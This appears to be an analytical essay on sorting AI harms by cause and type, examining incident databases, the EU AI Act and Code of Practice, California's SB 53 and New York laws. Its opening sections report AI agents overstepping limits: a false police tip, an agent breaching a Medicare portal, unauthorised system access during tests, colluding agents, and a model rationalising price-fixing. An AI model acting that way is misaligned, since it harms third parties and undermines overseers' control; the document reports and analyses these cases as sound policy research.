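The tip came from a test in which the model had to make up tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to a police site about unsolved murders, and the model filled in the form for witnesses. *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) quotes what it wrote: "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area." The site's system marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about it until Anthropic told them almost three months later.

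Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this sort of action and others on real websites, some of which belonged to American government agencies. Claude had submitted forms, run commands or obtained data when it should not have. The company judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and that most were forms of "persistence", in which Claude can't complete a task and works around a restriction instead of stopping. The false tip fits that description less well. It was an invented task on a real page, which is what Anthropic had asked for, so the design of the test was partly to blame.

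The Australian case is a clearer example of a runaway agent. In June 2026 OpenAI had an internal agent, running without the safeguards of its public models, research medical spending. The agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and took non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying there was no evidence that it had reached personal information.

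Both events are near-term by all four of Prunkl and Whittlestone's criteria. Existing systems caused them, the effects were immediate, the facts are fairly clear and the damage was small. But the Medicare breach happened because an agent went beyond what its operators allowed, a cause people usually classify as "long-term". Sorting harms by what the victims suffer puts the breach with ordinary data breaches, while sorting by cause puts it with loss of control.

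Collusion between AI agents, which is discussed almost entirely in safety papers, has also occurred in a mild form. Infosecurity Magazine describes a report by outside researchers who found about 18,000 posts on a little-known German wiki. The posts came from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's and were sharing answers to a research task. The harm to the wiki's owners was much like that of spam.

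How seriously to take such events depends on whether small failures are evidence about large ones. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four graver incidents, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It identified two failings, recklessness in pursuit of a task and biased reasoning, in which a model interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. The company had seen milder forms of both. In a simulated business, for example, another Claude model had found reasons to fix prices after describing the practice as unethical. Price-fixing harms consumers, so the same failing can lead both to a familiar social harm and to the early stages of an agent out of control. This is some of the best evidence from outside the laboratory for continuity between the two.

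But the mild cases didn't give Anthropic enough warning. It had seen nothing so severe in its tests before release, and it couldn't find a single root cause afterwards. Capability doesn't explain the severity in any simple way. In simulated versions of the tests, the worst model took harmful actions about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent. Anthropic thinks additional training accounts for some of the improvement.

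A large failure can therefore have the same cause as a small one and still be unexpected. Research on today's minor failures may well produce useful remedies for worse ones but help much less in predicting when those will happen. Anthropic was also judging its own products, and it has agreed to let METR investigate the incidents independently.

### How databases sort the same event

The AI Incident Database collects reports, mostly from the news, of events in which an AI system allegedly harmed or nearly harmed people, property or the environment. Editors group the reports by event, and researchers can then classify each event in more than one way. One scheme records what the system was for, what technology it used and what went wrong technically, and it separates known causes from possible ones. Users can therefore search by cause as well as by harm.

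The AI Risk Repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) also covers possible harms, because its compilers took their entries from other people's lists of risks. They classify each entry by whether a human or an AI system causes the harm, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it arises before or after the system's release. They also sort entries by subject into seven domains, which include discrimination and toxicity, privacy and security, and the failures and limitations of AI systems. Neither classification separates near-term from long-term harms. Timing is recorded only relative to the system's release, so a takeover in 2090 and a biased rejection last week could both count as harms after release.

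The Medicare breach is still hard to place. An AI system caused it during internal use, and it could go under privacy and security or under system failures. Whether it was intentional depends on whose intentions one means, since OpenAI didn't want a breach, but the agent took a series of steps towards the data. The hiring tool is easier to place. Its harm was unintended, was caused by an AI system after release, and falls under discrimination. These causal entries are so broad that an unintended harm caused by a released AI system in another domain would get the same ones. A funder couldn't tell from them whether one remedy would deal with both harms.

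Another problem with classifying harms by cause is that people's understanding of the cause can change. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in the AI incident monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, attributes the Claude cybersecurity cases to a malfunction caused by misconfigured test environments. That agreed with Anthropic's first account in July, which called the events closer to operational failures. In September the company decided that it had relied too much on the models' own explanations, and that their reasoning was also at fault. The remedy under the July account is to run tests more carefully, and the September account adds a need for different training. Both accounts can be right, since Anthropic still thinks that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents. But a researcher who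 counted causes from the OECD's label would have missed the models' reasoning, which is the cause that matters most for future systems.

### What the records miss

An event can enter a database only after somebody notices it and makes it public. OpenAI had documented the Medicare breach by August, after a review of "billions" of runs, and wrote to the Australian agency in September. The agency's staff first saw the email about 36 hours after it arrived. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reported that in October the company disclosed two further incidents that it rated "critical" and that had also gone undiscovered or undisclosed for months. OpenAI says AI developers do not yet have a clear standard for reporting misalignment. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes, far more than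 the public knew about. A rise in recorded incidents may therefore mean that agents are behaving worse, or that companies are looking harder and publishing more.

A list of incidents also leaves out how often nothing went wrong. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude might have had internet access, and found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. In August it found a fourth incident, a single run, among transcripts the first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found the same four incidents and no others as severe, which makes seven runs, or about one in 69 million. The rate fell because the second search was much wider, not because the models had behaved better. Most of the additional transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so they gave Claude no opportunity to do this sort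 of damage. Public databases usually don't include the total number of runs or the number in which the harm was possible.

Harms that build up gradually are even harder to record. The concentration of power and the weakening of institutions in Kasirzadeh's accumulative scenario don't happen on a specific date. A database may include a merger or a wave of layoffs, but readers would have to infer the trend from these entries.

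The hiring tool can also escape notice, although it is the standard example of a present harm. A woman it ranks too low usually learns only that she didn't get the job, so journalists have no event to report. Thousands of unfair rejections might never produce an entry, whereas a false police tip that nobody read got international coverage within days of its disclosure.

Catastrophes are missing from incident counts for a different reason. Nobody has lost control of an AI system on a scale that threatened humanity, and that would be true whether the yearly chance were one in a hundred or one in a million. Incident counts are most useful for harms that are frequent, sudden and visible. A funder who ranked projects by these counts would undervalue work on extinction, monopoly and biased hiring, which are usually labeled as different types of harm.

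## Laws and institutions that sort AI harms by type

A legislature can't compare every way of preventing harm each time a company releases an AI product, so it has to decide in advance who has which duties. It usually does this by describing a kind of product or a kind of harm. The AI laws now in force in Europe and the United States therefore show how this sorting works in practice and which harms it leaves out.

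### Europe's separate rules for uses and models

The European Union's AI Act has one set of rules for AI systems, meaning products with a particular use, and another for general-purpose models, such as the large language models that companies use to build many different products.

The duties for AI systems depend on how they are used. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, lists nine practices that the law bans, including social scoring and, from December 2026, apps that make sexual images of people without their consent. "High-risk" uses, such as software that sorts CVs, marks exams or scores people for loans, are legal but regulated. Most other uses carry light duties or none.

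The European Commission's *Employment*, a set of worked examples, classifies hiring software by how much it affects decisions about people, which is a sensible criterion for a regulator. A tool that ranks applicants is high-risk even if a recruiter can overrule it, because the ranking strongly influences who gets the job. Programs that only schedule interviews or search a company's past hiring decisions for signs of bias are exempt.

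For models, the duties depend on capability. *Article 51* of the EU AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as posing "systemic risk" if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it at least matches the most advanced models. The law presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, though the European Commission can change the figure as algorithms and chips improve.

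A risk is legally systemic only if it comes specifically from those advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread widely through products that other companies build on the model. The impact may come from the model's reach or from its effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

The law and social theorists mean different things by "systemic." If ten employers use the same small screening program and reject the same people, the law's rules on systemic risk don't apply, because the program isn't a general-purpose model. Yet the law treats the risk of someone making a pathogen with an advanced model's help as systemic, even though the pathogen would harm identifiable people one at a time.

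The two sets of rules are also taking effect at different times. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and enforcement began a year later. The rules for hiring tools were due to apply in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, postponed them, partly because the European standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the rules for hiring tools now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products from 2 August 2028. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and complains that the EU delayed the rules without fixing them.

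In December 2026, the developers of the most advanced models already have enforceable duties under the Act to deal with loss of control, while the high-risk duties for a company whose software ranks women below equally qualified men are still a year away. Ordinary equality law applies to that company in the meantime. This order is the opposite of what people would expect if they assume that regulators deal with "near-term" harms first. The high-risk rules affect far more companies and need more standards, so the delay doesn't show that Europe cares more about catastrophe.

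### Fundamental rights and the Code of Practice

The Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess systemic risks but doesn't set out a procedure. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted over nine months, gives companies a voluntary way to comply. The drafts started an argument over which risks every company should have to assess.

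Recital 110, in the preamble to the Act, includes harmful bias and discrimination in the same list of examples as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The third draft of the Code, from March 2025, separated them. It required companies to assess a short list of risks and put discrimination and privacy on an optional list.

The drafters did this because they thought other laws dealt with these harms better, and because they read the Act as covering only risks from the most advanced capabilities. Simple software can also discriminate, so discrimination doesn't clearly qualify as such a risk.

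*Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the digital-rights group Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), answers both. According to the preamble, systemic risks grow with a model's reach as well as its capabilities, and a slight bias in a model behind thousands of products may do more damage than a severe one in a single company's software. Some bias also gets worse as models improve. CDT cites research in which larger language models understood African-American English better and were also more prejudiced against it.

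CDT's best argument is that the other laws leave gaps. Suppose a start-up builds a hiring tool on a large company's model, and the bias comes from the model. The high-risk rules require the start-up to manage only risks it can reasonably reduce by changing its system's design or giving customers technical information. It can't retrain the model. The large company could, but the third draft did not require it to look for the problem, and it had to tell the start-up very little about its training data. The EU's Digital Services Act requires assessments of risks to fundamental rights, but only from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

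The start-up can still test several models and buy the least biased one. That gives developers a commercial reason to reduce bias, if customers run such tests and publish or act on the results.

In a joint letter with other civil society groups, CDT (2025) added that an optional list would weaken other safeguards. Outside evaluators would examine only the risks a company had identified, and the company could refuse to give its customers information about the rest.

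The final Code, published in July 2025, is a compromise. Every company that signs it must assess four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- people's loss of control over a model;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of powerful decision-makers.

For anything else, the company lists possible systemic risks, using examples that include discrimination, privacy, the environment and the concentration of power, and then examines each one to decide whether it is systemic. If it decides that discrimination is a systemic risk, it must test for discrimination, estimate the risk and judge whether the risk is acceptable. It can skip these steps if it concludes that the discrimination doesn't come specifically from advanced capabilities.

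Some critics of the drafts were fairly satisfied. *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, by the human rights organisation WITNESS, welcomes a "more comprehensive approach to defining systemic risk". Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, said he and his colleagues had secured important provisions on fundamental rights, though he thought companies had won important concessions too, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. On the companies' side, *AI Act* (2025), a statement by the technology industry association CCIA Europe, calls the burden on developers disproportionate.

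The final text does more for fundamental rights than the third draft, because a company must now consider discrimination before leaving it off its list. But the company still decides whether to include discrimination, a choice it doesn't have with weapons, and a shorter list saves it money.

### Fifty deaths in a single incident

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is much narrower. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* puts the number of companies covered at about five to eight. Large developers must publish plans for identifying and reducing "catastrophic risks" and face penalties if they break the law.

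The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, the harm must also arise from a single incident in which the model does one of a few listed things. The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* summarises these as helping to create a weapon of mass destruction, conducting a cyberattack, doing something that would be a crime if a human did it, and evading the control of its developer or user. The law firm Goodwin's guide, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), lists some exclusions, such as risks from information that is already public.

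Because of the words "single incident", the definition leaves out harm that builds up over many small incidents. Suppose hospitals used a very advanced model to decide which patients to see first, and its mistakes killed one patient a day. The 365 deaths in a year wouldn't meet the definition, because each would be a separate incident and because medical mistakes aren't on the list of conduct. A cyberattack that killed 51 people in one night would meet it.

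*AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (Brauner and Chan, 2023) describes how the Dutch tax authority used AI risk profiles to wrongly accuse families of fraud, pushing tens of thousands of them into poverty. This scandal would also not count as a catastrophic risk under SB 53, however much total harm it did.

The threshold is also less strict than it looks because it applies to harm that *could* happen. A developer must plan for an attack that might kill 51 people before anybody has died. The OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal came nowhere near causing 50 deaths, but a developer that learns of such a breach has reason to raise its estimate of what a more capable agent might do. The definition also covers a developer's own use of its models, including agents that run only inside the company.

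New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows the same approach. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 set the threshold at 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. The Future of Privacy Forum noted that it also required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, a narrower standard than California's. Legislators revised the bill before it became law. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours.

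New York City regulates the hiring tool very differently. Under Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since 2023, employers may use automated screening only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The auditor compares how often the software selects people of each sex and racial or ethnic group. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the software. The law sets no minimum number of victims. But it requires only an audit and disclosure, so an employer with a bad result may keep using the tool unless doing so violates ordinary discrimination law.

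The table shows how far these laws reach the four example harms.

| Harm | EU rules for high-risk uses | EU rules for advanced models, under the Code | California's SB 53 | New York City's Local Law 144 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring tool | Yes, from December 2027 | Only if it runs on an advanced model whose developer judges the bias to be a systemic risk | No | Yes, through audits and disclosure |
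| AI help with a biological weapon | No | Yes | Yes, if the attack could reach the threshold | No |
| Slow concentration of economic power | No | The developer must consider it, but may decide that it isn't systemic | No | No |
| Agent outside its operators' control | Only if it is part of a high-risk use | Yes | Yes, if the harm could reach the threshold | No |

Existing rules handle the concentration of power worst, because it is too gradual for a list of uses or a count of deaths to identify. The Code names this harm but leaves each developer to judge whether its own success endangers society. Even an honest developer would struggle to judge this, because it can see its own sales but not the whole economy. Competition law is the more natural remedy. The EU's Digital Markets Act restricts the largest technology firms, but as CDT points out, it covers only some developers of advanced models,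 and only for certain services.

Some versions of the other harms are not covered either. A small laboratory might train a model that is good at biology and bad at everything else, using too little computing power for SB 53 to apply. An agent that disrupts a thousand small businesses and costs each one $10,000 does $10 million of damage, a hundredth of California's $1 billion threshold.

### Institutes and company frameworks

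Governments also sort harms when they decide what their experts should work on. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In its announcement, the government listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse among the institute's concerns, and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the institute's work would not change, which suggests that the announcement partly described what the institute was already doing.

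The new boundary mostly separates crime and national security from fairness, although the institute also pays for research on keeping AI under human control. It doesn't separate present harms from future ones, since criminals already use AI for fraud and to make images of child abuse. Whether bias now goes unexamined depends on who else can test for it. The institute has people who can examine a large language model, but it has no enforcement powers. Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission enforces the law against discrimination, but its staff are lawyers and policy specialists, and it may not have anyone who can examine such a model.

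Companies make a similar choice in their safety frameworks. Silva and Oduro found that these frameworks hardly ever treat discrimination as a reason to hold back a model. Regulation probably reinforces this pattern. METR's *Safety and Security Framework*, a sample for an imaginary developer, draws mainly on the Code's third draft and covers the four risks that the final Code makes compulsory. An updated version (2025) keeps those four as the main categories and adds any other systemic risks the developer identifies. The Georgetown research centre CSET thinks the Code may shape what people expect of developers worldwide, in which case its list of four will matter outside Europe too.

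One reason to leave bias out of a framework of this kind is that every language model is biased to some degree, so a developer would find it hard to name the level at which it would refuse to release one. A developer can also often correct a biased model after release, whereas a terrorist who has already obtained the missing steps for making a pathogen can't be made to forget them. However, manipulation is on the compulsory list even though it is just as hard to measure as bias.

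### What legislators gain by sorting

These gaps have to be weighed against the burden of broad duties. If every AI company had to assess every harm, a company that makes interview-scheduling software would have to hire a microbiologist to check for biological risks. Most companies would probably buy a standard report instead and learn nothing from it.

The chairs and vice-chairs who led drafting of the Code's safety chapter made this case in a statement published alongside the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They wrote the chapter assuming it would bind only 5 to 15 companies. Demanding duties are reasonable for a company with thousands of engineers, but the chairs feared that the threshold of 10²⁵ operations would soon cover hundreds of models. They wanted the Commission to raise the threshold, look for measures other than computing power, and say clearly that the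 duties apply only to risks specific to the most advanced models.

Narrow duties are also easier to enforce. A court can tell whether a developer published a plan for preventing cyberattacks, but would have much more trouble deciding whether the developer had done enough about "harm from AI" in general. A company that broke such a vague rule could fairly complain that it hadn't known what the rule required.

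Regulators also benefit from specialising. The chairs praised Britain's institute for recruiting experts from the leading AI companies. It approached candidates directly, paid far more than government usually does and hired quickly. Such experts are scarce, and most know about dangerous capabilities rather than employment law.

These are good reasons for having several laws, each with a limited scope, but they don't justify every limit. California's developers could report a risk of 60 deaths spread over a month as easily as a risk of 60 deaths in one night. Nor do they justify the limits of Europe's compulsory list, since a company that already tests its model for manipulation could add a test for discrimination at a modest cost. A system that sorts harms by type works well only if somebody checks for harms that no category covers, and none of these laws gives anyone that job for AI as a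 whole.

### Whether anyone has to choose

In *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2024), law professors Tokson, Arbel and Lin argue that legislators can address present and future harms together. They say serious harms of either kind call for oversight at every major stage, from design and training to release and later changes. Rules against present harms also help with future ones, because legislators can amend an existing law when a new danger appears. Worry about catastrophe can bring political support and money to regulation that also covers discrimination and privacy.

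Their main example is red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The same exercise can show whether the model produces abusive text, how easily people can manipulate it, and how much dangerous information it contains.

Europe's experience partly supports them. When apps for making fake nude pictures became a problem, legislators could add them to the AI Act's list of banned practices without writing a separate law. But the same regulation also postponed the rules for hiring tools by sixteen months, which shows that a law that is easy to amend is also easy to weaken.

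Red teaming also serves both aims only if the testers look for both kinds of harm. A biologist can test whether a model helps with a pathogen by asking it about pathogens, but testing whether it favours men requires giving it hundreds of matched CVs and comparing the rankings. The tests can share access to the model, secure computers and a legal power to demand answers, all of which are expensive to set up. Each kind of harm still needs its own test, and under the Code a company must test for help with pathogens but may decide not to test for bias in ranking CVs.

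Brauner and Chan reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They trace many present harms, and the danger of extinction, to the same two causes: developers can't make AI reliably do what they intend, and competition pushes them to release it anyway. Their example is a health system's software that used past spending as a measure of medical need, so Black patients, on whom the system had spent less, received less care. They recommend independent audits, public oversight of computing power, human control of critical decisions, and more money for research on safety and social effects. They accept that work on present harms sometimes differs from work on extinction.

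Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, propose a form of cooperation that doesn't depend on shared causes. They borrow the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law, in which people adopt a policy together without agreeing on the reasons for it. Such agreements suit situations where people have to act before anyone can settle the underlying dispute. Countries with very different philosophies accepted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in this way.

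Stix and Maas suggest four subjects on which people concerned with the near term and the long term could agree:

- norms for publishing AI research that others might misuse;
- limits on military AI;
- protection of public debate from AI-made disinformation;
- protection of people's independence from surveillance and hidden manipulation.

People who worry about different harms can vote for the same bill. For example, one person might want to restrict manipulative AI because it exploits people today, and another because a future government could use it to make its values permanent.

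They argue that division is harmful, and point to nanotechnology, where a public quarrel between two prominent scientists in 2003 reduced a complicated field to a caricature. By contrast, the scientists who opposed missile defence in the 1950s and 1960s agreed on concrete goals and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty that limited it. These few chosen cases show that experts with a specific request are easier for a government to work with, but they can't prove that unity was decisive, since the treaty also suited both superpowers.

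Stix and Maas describe three weaknesses of such agreements. An agreement can break down without warning because nobody has worked out its limits. It can cut short a discussion that would have produced a better policy. It may also cover only vague principles, such as "responsible AI", that don't commit anyone to anything.

The AI Act shows both the promise and the first of these weaknesses. Legislators with different fears could all support a definition of systemic risk that mentioned both public security and fundamental rights. That agreement ended when the drafters of the Code had to decide what companies must test, and they split the risks along the old division into a compulsory list and an optional one. Yet harmful manipulation stayed on the compulsory list, and it is close to two of the subjects on which Stix and Maas had expected agreement. The Code justifies including it by citing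 the danger to democracy and fundamental rights, and the same skill at persuasion could help a runaway AI agent get around its operators.

### Where the aims conflict

Addressing one category of AI risk can get in the way of addressing others, if only because regulators have limited staff. Tokson and colleagues are too optimistic in seeing little reason to expect this. The chairs of the Code wanted the safety unit of the EU's AI Office to grow to 100 people, and the whole AI Act team to grow to 200. However large the office gets, an expert it hires to study loss of control isn't available to study hiring software that year.

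Publication causes a deeper conflict. People who fight discrimination want companies to publish what their tests find, so that victims, journalists and other researchers can check it. But a detailed report on how a model helped testers design a pathogen would be useful to terrorists. The Code's second draft encouraged companies to publish their assessments with the dangerous parts removed. Under the third draft, they had to publish only what was necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, as CDT complained. Secrecy that makes sense for findings about weapons can then extend to findings about bias, which would endanger nobody if published. Sorting harms by type helps here, because separate rules for the two kinds of finding would solve most of the problem.

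Chen fears that activists will end up auditing AI systems when they wanted to challenge the surveillance of workers and the taking of data that those systems depend on. He compares "AI safety" with the "right to safety" that the Truman administration promised Black Americans in the 1940s. In the political scientist Naomi Murakawa's account, a campaign against racist violence turned into a programme to professionalise the police, and reformers could then object only to how fairly the state punished people, not to how much. Chen's comparison is a warning, not evidence about AI, but it identifies people who would lose something by joining the coalition that Tokson and colleagues recommend. For example, an audit can make a system for monitoring warehouse staff more accurate, even though the staff may not want to be monitored at all.

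The hardest conflict concerns models that anyone can download. Tokson and colleagues see an advantage in rules against present harms because they might discourage the release of such models. That would make an AI-assisted biological attack less likely. But small companies, universities and poorer countries use downloadable models to avoid depending on a few large firms, and outside researchers use them to study bias without asking a developer's permission. Licences and expensive safety tests also favour the largest firms, which can most easily afford them. A legislature that wants to prevent both mass death and a lasting concentration of power has to decide how much of one danger to accept to reduce the other.
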